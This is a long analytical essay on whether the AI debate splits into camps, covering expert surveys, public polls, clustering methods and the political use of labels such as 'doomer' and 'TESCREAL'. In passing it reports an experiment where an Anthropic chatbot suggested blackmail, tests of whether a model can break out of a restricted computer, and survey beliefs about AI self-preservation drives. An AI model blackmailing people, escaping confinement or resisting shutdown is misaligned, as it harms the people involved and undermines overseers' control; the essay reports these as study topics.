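Sorting texts can show which combinations of views are possible, but not how many people hold them. Surveys can help, but "camps" in a survey may mean two things. It may mean that people's answers are correlated, so that someone who thinks AI is easy to control also tends to think its dangers are exaggerated. Or it may mean that people cluster around a few sets of answers, with few people in between. The first can be true without the second. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, but many people are of middling height and weight.

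People's answers about AI do go together to some extent, especially among experts. The evidence that people bunch is much weaker.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the best-known evidence for two camps of experts. Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and reports that they cluster into two viewpoints. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want very capable AI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

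Field found these viewpoints by checking which beliefs went together. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He didn't sort the respondents into groups, so his results don't show how many people held each viewpoint or a mixture of the two.

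| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
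| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The averages are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Many respondents must have held parts of both viewpoints. 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

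The safety researchers differ from the other groups on whether people can turn AI off, but much less on whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. Academics and industry workers average close to 3 on several statements. That could mean most of them are unsure, or that half agree and half disagree, and only the full distribution of answers would show which.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. In the survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were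 somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. But members of a safety fellowship are likely to know the term and to be worried, so recruiting them would produce some of this pattern by itself. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed respondents' views.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) overstates Field's result when it credits him with identifying "two polarized camps" of experts. He measured correlations between beliefs, not a gap between groups of people. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described three positions on whether people might lose control of AI. Some experts thought it implausible and some thought it likely. Others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention, so they agreed with the sceptics about the odds and with the worried experts about what to do.

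Even people who take the risk of extinction seriously disagree about a lot. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard account in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two rejected it. Some thought that campaigning for a pause had been a mistake. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the full range of opinion was probably wider.

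### What the two sides disagree about

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either figure. But when the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Whether the same people could look like two distant camps therefore depends on the question. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the exercise can't show how many experts hold views in between.

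In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a less selective group, the guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the reasons behind them, and to label each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and asked whether one person could hold both.

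| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Opposing pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 | 25.7% |

On existential risk, the podcast guests look like two sides. Few conclusions are neutral, and most pairs of opposing conclusions conflict. On jobs, nearly two-thirds of the opposing pairs are compatible. For example, an optimist may say that AI will create new kinds of work and a pessimist that it will widen inequality, and both could be right. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the damage will correct itself without government action, and whether the government should still act if the change helps people on average.

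When speakers did contradict each other about extinction or jobs, they usually disagreed about causes or forecasts. These accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements about extinction and 86% of those about jobs. Values accounted for 11% and 7%, and current facts were also seldom the source. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had also differed mainly over forecasts and causes. This is encouraging because evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts more easily than moral ones.

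But podcast guests are a poor sample of experts, let alone of everyone else. A host may prefer guests with striking opinions, which would leave fewer guests with moderate views. Each comparison also covers only one topic, so it doesn't test whether people who are pessimistic about extinction are also pessimistic about jobs. In a camp in the usual sense, people's views on different topics would go together.

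### Who works with whom

Researchers' choice of collaborators is another possible sign of camps. Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, as the history of the two communities showed. To check how much separation would appear by chance, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the co-author network, leaving the links unchanged. In the real network, five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, so the fields are more separate than chance would produce, but not enormously so.

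Their evidence that the fields depend on a few people to connect them is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but when the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of this dependence arises because some authors have far more collaborators than others across the whole network, and little of it comes from a division between the fields.

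Co-authorship also isn't a measure of opinion, since two researchers who have never met may want exactly the same law.

### Why a clustering method finds groups even when there are none

Researchers can look for camps directly with a clustering method, which divides people into groups with similar answers. But such a method will return groups whether or not the population contains any.

Suppose twelve people score their concern about AI, and their scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. With a common method called k-means, a researcher chooses the number of groups, and the method sorts people so that the scores within each group are as close together as possible. If she chooses three, the groups are people 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. She could call them enthusiasts, pragmatists and alarmists, but person 4 is closer to person 5, a "pragmatist", than to person 1, a fellow "enthusiast".

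Now suppose twelve other people score 1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 11, 11, 12 and 12. These scores do form three bunches. The table shows how much of the variation in each set of scores remains inside the groups, measured by squared distances from each group's average.

| Number of groups | Evenly spread scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 24% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 1% |

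Three groups account for 90% of the variation in the evenly spread scores, even though those scores don't form distinct groups. Each extra group improves the fit in both columns. With bunched scores, the third group removes nearly all the remaining variation and the fourth removes almost none, while with evenly spread scores the improvement shrinks gradually.

Real surveys have many questions and careless answers, so the contrast is rarely this clear. A better test is to fit two models to part of the sample, one that sorts people into groups and one that places them along one or more continuous scales, and see which better predicts everyone else's answers. Researchers can also use the continuous model to simulate thousands of respondents and run the clustering method on them. If the simulated respondents form groups as distinct as the real ones, the original groups are not evidence of camps.

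Getting the same groups again isn't enough. The method would divide the twelve evenly spread people in the same way every time.

### Groups in surveys of the public

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied a related method to the answers of 5,255 American adults, whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms, such as job losses, bias and impersonation. The other three asked whether they were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. The researchers reported four classes:

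| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Scattered, with many "not at all" or "not too" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

Nobody asked the "Concerned Pragmatists" whether AI development should continue, so it's unclear whether they belong to the managed-progress camp, though they sound like it. They also held much the same view of regulation as the most alarmed class, with 65% of the pragmatists and 67% of the extremely alarmed thinking it hadn't gone far enough. These two classes make up 72% of adults and differ mainly in how strongly they express their worries.

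Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind, not just in how concerned they are. Their results give only limited support for this. The fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried, without reaching a best number. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample.

Their method also assumes that a person's class explains why their answers go together, so answers to different questions should be unrelated within a class. But they were still related in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The researchers attribute this mostly to questions that shared an answer scale. One would also expect it if people in the same class varied in how worried they were.

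The same four classes appeared when any one question was left out, but that could also happen if people's views lay along a smooth scale. The study's best evidence against a single scale is that the Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI's driving compared with people's, although two other classes were more worried about AI in general. A single scale of concern can't easily explain this, but two smooth scales, one for concern and another for trust, might.

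Other surveys have produced different numbers of groups. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports three in Sweden, with almost half the respondents in an optimistic class, 42% in an ambivalent one and 11% in a sceptical or indifferent one. Most of the ambivalent Swedes expected mass unemployment and a superintelligence that people couldn't control, so "ambivalent" has a very different meaning there than in the American study. The researchers chose three classes partly because they were easier to interpret. An earlier American study, summarised by Rafe and colleagues, found five. These different counts are some evidence that the groups aren't natural camps, although the surveys also differed in their questions, countries and years.

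In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested whether attitudes to AI are part of a wider worldview. They used provisional World Values Survey data to group 40,960 people in 24 countries by social position and other values, such as their views on religion, authority and trust in institutions. They considered attitudes to AI only after forming the groups. If those attitudes followed the same divisions, some groups should have strongly favoured AI and others strongly opposed it.

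In each of the eleven groups, between 49.1% and 62.2% of people thought AI was good for humanity, so every group contained large numbers on both sides. General optimism about science and technology predicted people's opinion of AI better than their group did. The groups were only moderately stable. When the researchers reran the method with different settings, the new groups' similarity to the originals scored between 0.43 and 0.68, where 1 means identical and 0 is what chance would produce.

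### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Critics of the pause letter argued that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. If so, the two concerns should compete for the public's attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They published their hypotheses before running the experiments.

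Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In later experiments, participants separately rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

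Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the study's best evidence that catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

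Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate scales, so a person can score high on both. Dividing people into "doomers" and critics of present harms leaves no place for someone who does.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading a few headlines, but the critics also worry about research money and politicians' time. A government with one small AI office might still have to choose between studying biased hiring software and studying loss of control. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded more narrowly that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems.

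Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What Americans want

Most American adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

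The poll also asked what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half said this about promoting technological innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three, but differed more on the environment and competition with other countries.

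Other polls from 2026 had similar results. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found majority support for stricter rules on AI and data centres, and distrust of big technology companies among supporters of both parties. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that shift since January, though many people were unsure or knew little about the subject. In December, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) found growing worry that AI was moving too fast. Young adults drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

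None of these results measures how many people want AI development to continue under rules, but the AP-NORC figures allow a rough estimate. If 80% want the government to make protecting workers a high priority and 50% say the same about innovation, then between 30% (80 + 50 − 100) and 50% want both. By the same reasoning, at least 14% think AI is developing too fast but still want the government to promote innovation.

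So between 30% and 50% of American adults appear to want the government both to encourage AI and to protect people from its effects. The managed-progress camp could be larger, because some people may want AI progress to continue without thinking the government needs to promote it. It could also be smaller, because some people who value innovation may be thinking of medical software and not frontier AI. These doubts about what people meant matter much more than the poll's margin of error of about three percentage points.

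### How the question changes the size of the middle

The way a pollster words a question can make the middle look small or very large. Imagine 100 people with these views:

- 10 want AI developed faster, with few rules.
- 25 want new rules but are happy with the pace.
- 50 want new rules and a slower pace.
- 15 want a permanent ban.

| Question | Answers | Size of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too slowly, at about the right pace or too fast? | 10 too slowly, 25 about right, 65 too fast | 25 |
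| Should governments leave AI alone, allow it under rules or ban it? | 10 leave it alone, 75 allow it under rules, 15 ban it | 75 |
| Should AI development continue? | 85 yes, 15 no | None |

The share of the group in the middle ranges from zero to three-quarters depending on the question, even though nobody changes their mind. The answers to the first question are close to AP-NORC's real results, but nobody knows how the 64% who said "too fast" in the real poll divide between people who want a slower pace and people who want AI to stop.

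Many people who seem to oppose AI when asked a simple question may only oppose using it unsupervised. Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Asked how they felt about AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% said they were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. But when they were asked about particular tasks and could accept AI with human review, respondents were generally open to it.

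Survey results can also leave out people who have no opinion. The World Values Survey asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity and offered no answer in between. Of the 40,960 people in Flanders and Nungsari's sample, 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad. The other 7,157 had mostly not heard of AI or didn't know. The share who said good is 57% without this last group and 47% with it, before any adjustment for the make-up of the sample.

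A pollster could measure the managed-progress camp by asking the same people whether AI development should ever stop for good, how fast it should go, and what the government should do for those it harms. The pollster would also need to publish how many people gave each combination of answers. Most polls report separate percentages for each question, which show only the smallest and largest size the camp could be.

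## How are camp labels used and misused?

People usually know the camps in the AI debate by nicknames, most of which their opponents made popular. They are convenient but reveal little about what a person wants done. A lobbyist can apply the same nickname to people who disagree about nearly everything.

### Where the names came from

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation, and around 2018 it became the name of a popular cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette. In the AI debate it usually means someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and opponents of regulation use it most. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports, for example, that David Sacks blames consumers' dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".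 A few people half accept the name, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who called a 2023 post "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)".

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Followers of effective accelerationism popularised it as an insult for anyone who wants AI to slow down, and its resemblance to "incel", a word for men who blame women for their lack of sex, helped it catch on. Hardly anyone calls themselves a decel. But the journalist Casey Newton used the word as ordinary shorthand in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, writing about a 2024 conference that might have brought together "e/accs and decels", though he didn't hear anyone there say that AI should speed up.

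The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many were skilled craftsmen who used machines themselves and objected to employers using new ones to cut wages. Today people mostly use the word for anyone who dislikes technology, but some critics of the tech industry proudly call themselves Luddites. One is the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the movement.

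*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) notes that people who refuse to use AI get called Luddites, and suggests another comparison from the same period. During enclosure, English landowners turned common land into private property, and the article argues that AI could begin something similar in science. This comparison is about ownership. A scientist can find AI very useful and still object to a few companies controlling access to knowledge.

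Nineteenth-century Americans used "booster" for people who talked up their own towns, a habit Sinclair Lewis mocked in his 1922 novel *Babbitt*. Critics of AI now use it for people who exaggerate the technology's benefits. Those people tend to call themselves something else, such as Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist".

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share roots in eugenics and inspire the race to build artificial general intelligence. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, apparently as a joke. In 2023, James Hughes and a co-author objected that the label ignores left-wing futurists like Hughes, who wants public ownership and universal services.

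The label is a better guide to where people's ideas came from than to the policies they support. People with opposing politics have read the same things. Justen mentions that Greg Brockman reportedly organised a reading group for LessWrong, the forum where many AI safety ideas developed, years before he became OpenAI's president. Brockman now helps fund the campaign for light regulation, while many of the forum's other readers want AI paused.

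### Making "doomer" cover moderates

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll which found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The label "doomer" would cover most Americans if it applied to everyone who holds that belief.

Lobbyists and critics use the word "doomer" broadly. The essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* calls several policy groups "AI Doomer" lobbyists. One reader objected to treating the groups as a single movement and doubted that so many could share one plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry apply the word to the whole AI safety community. That community includes both MIRI, which wants a treaty to stop superintelligence, and people who only want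 large developers to publish their safety plans.

Stretching the label lets a lobbyist answer a moderate proposal by attacking an extreme one. Someone who wants companies to report serious incidents is making a claim about costs and benefits. Pointing out that other people with the same label expect everyone to die doesn't address that claim.

The label can also spread blame. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. People who predict extinction should think about how a desperate reader might react. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the book to ask governments for a treaty, and most people the label covers had nothing to do with the book or the attack.

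The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a way to avoid some of this confusion in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He has doubted the doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which described safety as a normal part of engineering because developers test a technology and keep adjusting it. A person can therefore want well-tested AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

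This distinction is useful to a union official or a nurse who wants safer software and gets called a doomer. It is less useful inside AI companies, where the same tests, such as whether a model can break out of a restricted computer, matter both to people who fear extinction and to people who fear an ordinary cyberattack. Pinker's main opponent, Alexander, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. He therefore thinks survival is at least twice as likely as extinction, which isn't what most people would mean by "doom".

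"AI safety" is also an ambiguous label. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described how the phrase first referred to fears of catastrophe and later expanded to cover bias and false information. By then, Elon Musk and his allies were using it to mean removing limits on what AI could say, so two politicians could both promise "AI safety" and vote for opposite rules on chatbots.

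### Guessing beliefs from policies

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by accusing effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Anthropic has historical ties to the movement, but a person who doesn't know what effective altruism is could want the same limits because they care about privacy or think the models make too many mistakes to choose targets.

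"Effective altruist" has since become a general insult for people who want AI regulated. In September, an official Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini explains that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. The movement is an easy target because about 70% of its members leaned left and 75% were white in a 2024 survey. Regulation is much less partisan, as majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

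Public concern seems to have grown since the attacks began. That doesn't prove the attacks backfired, because people were also hearing a lot of alarming news about AI.

Observers can make the same mistake about allies of the safety movement if they infer these allies' views on extinction from their choice of partners. The conservative writer Joe Allen helped create a group called Humans First with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen thought their warnings could inspire a social movement even if they were exaggerated.

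### Guessing motives from money

In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. The advocates called this an attempt to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more detailed attack, comparing safety experts to the people who once advised social media companies on disinformation. Its targets include METR, which tests AI models. The foundation points out that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

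Neither fact helps anyone judge METR's work. Its chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly. The federal money goes to an organisation METR works with and comes from an administration that opposes strict AI rules, so if it influenced METR at all, it might well make METR less critical of AI companies. It is more useful to ask whether a funder would gain from a particular result and whether anyone else can check that result. Dave Karpf raised a similar question when he asked who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic.

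The safety movement's money does deserve scrutiny. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit from rules that suited the company.

Some of this money now pays for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, an independent YouTuber, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail. It did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the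 company's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Viewers are entitled to know who paid for a video and to question a title like that.

Even a direct payment may not reveal what someone believes. Hank Green, who made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

Other critics think the money makes the movement too gentle with AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo also sees a danger that safety advocates will avoid proposals that would hurt the companies too much. Sacks and Williams can point to the same donors, investments and friendships, so those ties don't show whether the movement is too hostile to the industry or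 too friendly.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon was already worried about AI before he joined OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he timed his resignation with help from a network of effective altruists. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere. If Goertzel is right, some news reports were wrong to imply that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who suddenly became frightened. But help with publicity wouldn't make Coxon's warning false, and his claims about competition between the companies would still need an answer.

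### The attack on safety advocates in September 2026

Criticism of safety advocates surged on Twitter, now called X, after Coxon resigned on 8 September. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was driving it. Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including these four:

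- effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
- METR deserves distrust
- existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary

He then counted how often each line of attack appeared over time. The arguments had circulated for years, but each became much more common right after the resignation. Johnston thinks critics turned to METR because Amodei's September essay had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

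Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. They included the super PAC network Leading the Future, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Commentators with no known industry ties, such as the health influencer Mike Adams, also posted heavily. A few critics were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

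Johnston's method is better at finding the loudest critics than at showing how many people agreed with them. If 40 accounts with industry ties each posted 100 times and 6,000 users without such ties each posted once, the 40 accounts would write 40% of the 10,000 tweets but make up less than 1% of the critics. A study of the few dozen busiest accounts would find only people with industry ties, even though nearly all the critics had none.

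The timing also can't show that anyone coordinated the posts. Coxon's thread had reached 173 million views by the time Johnston published his analysis, so people who already disliked effective altruism had an obvious reason to discuss it that week. Shared drafts, payments for particular posts or messages agreeing on what to say would be better evidence. Johnston could also have collected posts by safety advocates in the same way, to see whether organisations with a stake in the outcome dominated that side as much.

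Some of the nine lines of attack are also ordinary arguments, which can be right or wrong regardless of who makes them. For example, Wimbish and Dayen, who are not allies of the industry, also want officials to use existing law instead of panicking about extinction.

Johnston has a stake in this dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He concedes that many safety groups have plenty of money and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He says the critics' accusation of a paid influence campaign applies equally to the critics themselves. This fairly answers people who dismiss safety advocates because of their funders, but it doesn't show that the critics' arguments are wrong. His analysis is more useful as a warning to politicians, who might otherwise mistake a flood of hostile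 posts for a spontaneous change in public opinion.

### Dario Amodei, doomer and salesman

Amodei has attracted labels that imply opposite things about him. In July 2025, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer" and say he wants to slow things down, Fortune (2025) reported. He gave his father's death as the reason. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a breakthrough had made the disease, once fatal in half of cases, 95% curable, according to Big Technology. That loss gave him good reason to want technology to move quickly.

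Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used a version of the word against other people. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that catastrophe is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had caused a backlash by demanding extreme action without enough evidence.

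Amodei also disputed their standard argument that AI will seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. He said that today's models don't fixate on one goal. They learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they train on, and later training selects among these. He still considered loss of control a real risk, because models behave in strange ways that developers struggle to predict.

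In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how Amodei's essay treated people who were more worried than Amodei. He said Amodei was presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and dismissing anyone who spoke too plainly. The complaint is fair about the word "quasi-religious", which describes how people think without showing that they are wrong, but it is less fair about the rest of the essay, which offers an argument.

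Others saw the essay as advertising. Quartz said Amodei might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic had updated its chatbot on the same day. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* noted that Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars at a valuation of $350 billion, which gave Amodei a large financial interest in presenting himself as the solution to AI's dangers.

That interest is real, but the timing is weak evidence of his motives, since AI companies update their products so often that almost any date would look suspicious. The labels "doomer" and "salesman" are also hard to reconcile, because a doomer believes in the danger while a salesman exaggerates it to make the product seem powerful. Someone can believe a warning and profit from it, but critics who call the same essay both hysterical and cynical need to choose one charge or explain how both can be true.

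AFP's September guide, which eNCA published three days after Amodei's essay on pacing, put him among the doomers. By then he did want to slow AI down, which was part of the charge he had resented in 2025. He had already said in January that much stronger action might become necessary if evidence of concrete danger emerged. But he still didn't believe that catastrophe was inevitable. He is a doomer if the word means someone prominent who warns about AI, but not by his own definition.

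### Are there two kinds of AI sceptic?

Newton's 2024 article divided AI's critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp and associated the first with outside critics, especially the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Newton argued that such critics focus on AI's mistakes and overlook how quickly it is improving.

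Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, replied that this left out most sceptics. He described about nine groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) and admitted that even his list was incomplete.

| Riley's group | What its members doubt or oppose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | That bigger language models will be enough for general intelligence | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
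| Neuroscientists and linguists | That fluent language proves understanding | Ev Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald |
| Artists and writers | That AI can replace human expression | Ted Chiang, Eryk Salvaggio |
| Educators | That AI in schools will live up to its promises | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| "The DAIR wing" | That companies will use AI for the public's benefit | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
| "The neo-Luddite wing" | That generative AI is a sound business or good for workers | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
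| "The Princeton School" | That AI is powerful enough to kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical sceptics | That models work as well as people claim | Simon Willison |
| Gary Marcus | Several of the above | Marcus himself |

Riley thought only the neo-Luddite wing came close to believing that AI was fake and sucked. Gebru and Bender, for example, see the power of AI companies as real and dangerous, which is almost the opposite of how Newton described outside critics. Even Marcus told Newton that powerful AI would arrive, though he thought generative AI was very unlikely to deliver it.

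Karpf also objected in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, arguing that AI was real but the hype was manufactured, a view that fits neither camp. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed with some of Newton's points but found the essay as a whole poorly thought out. Marcus later wrote in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton stood by his two camps.

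Newton has turned out to be largely right about the technology. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers Amodei had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, which is hard to explain if language models were a passing fad, as some sceptics claimed in 2024. But Newton's division of the critics is still flawed, because most of the people on Riley's list never thought AI was fake. A writer who answers only the weakest sceptics can win that argument without addressing the others' objections, such as Watters's complaint about who decides what AI is for.

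Newton's division into camps also obscures an agreement about policy. He and Marcus both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and Newton acknowledged that both camps thought AI could go very badly. A politician who read only about their quarrel might not realise that they would support the same bill.

This kind of oversimplification is more damaging because the larger AI camps have money behind them. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. She thinks this has weakened their response just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

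### Protesting against "AI" as one thing

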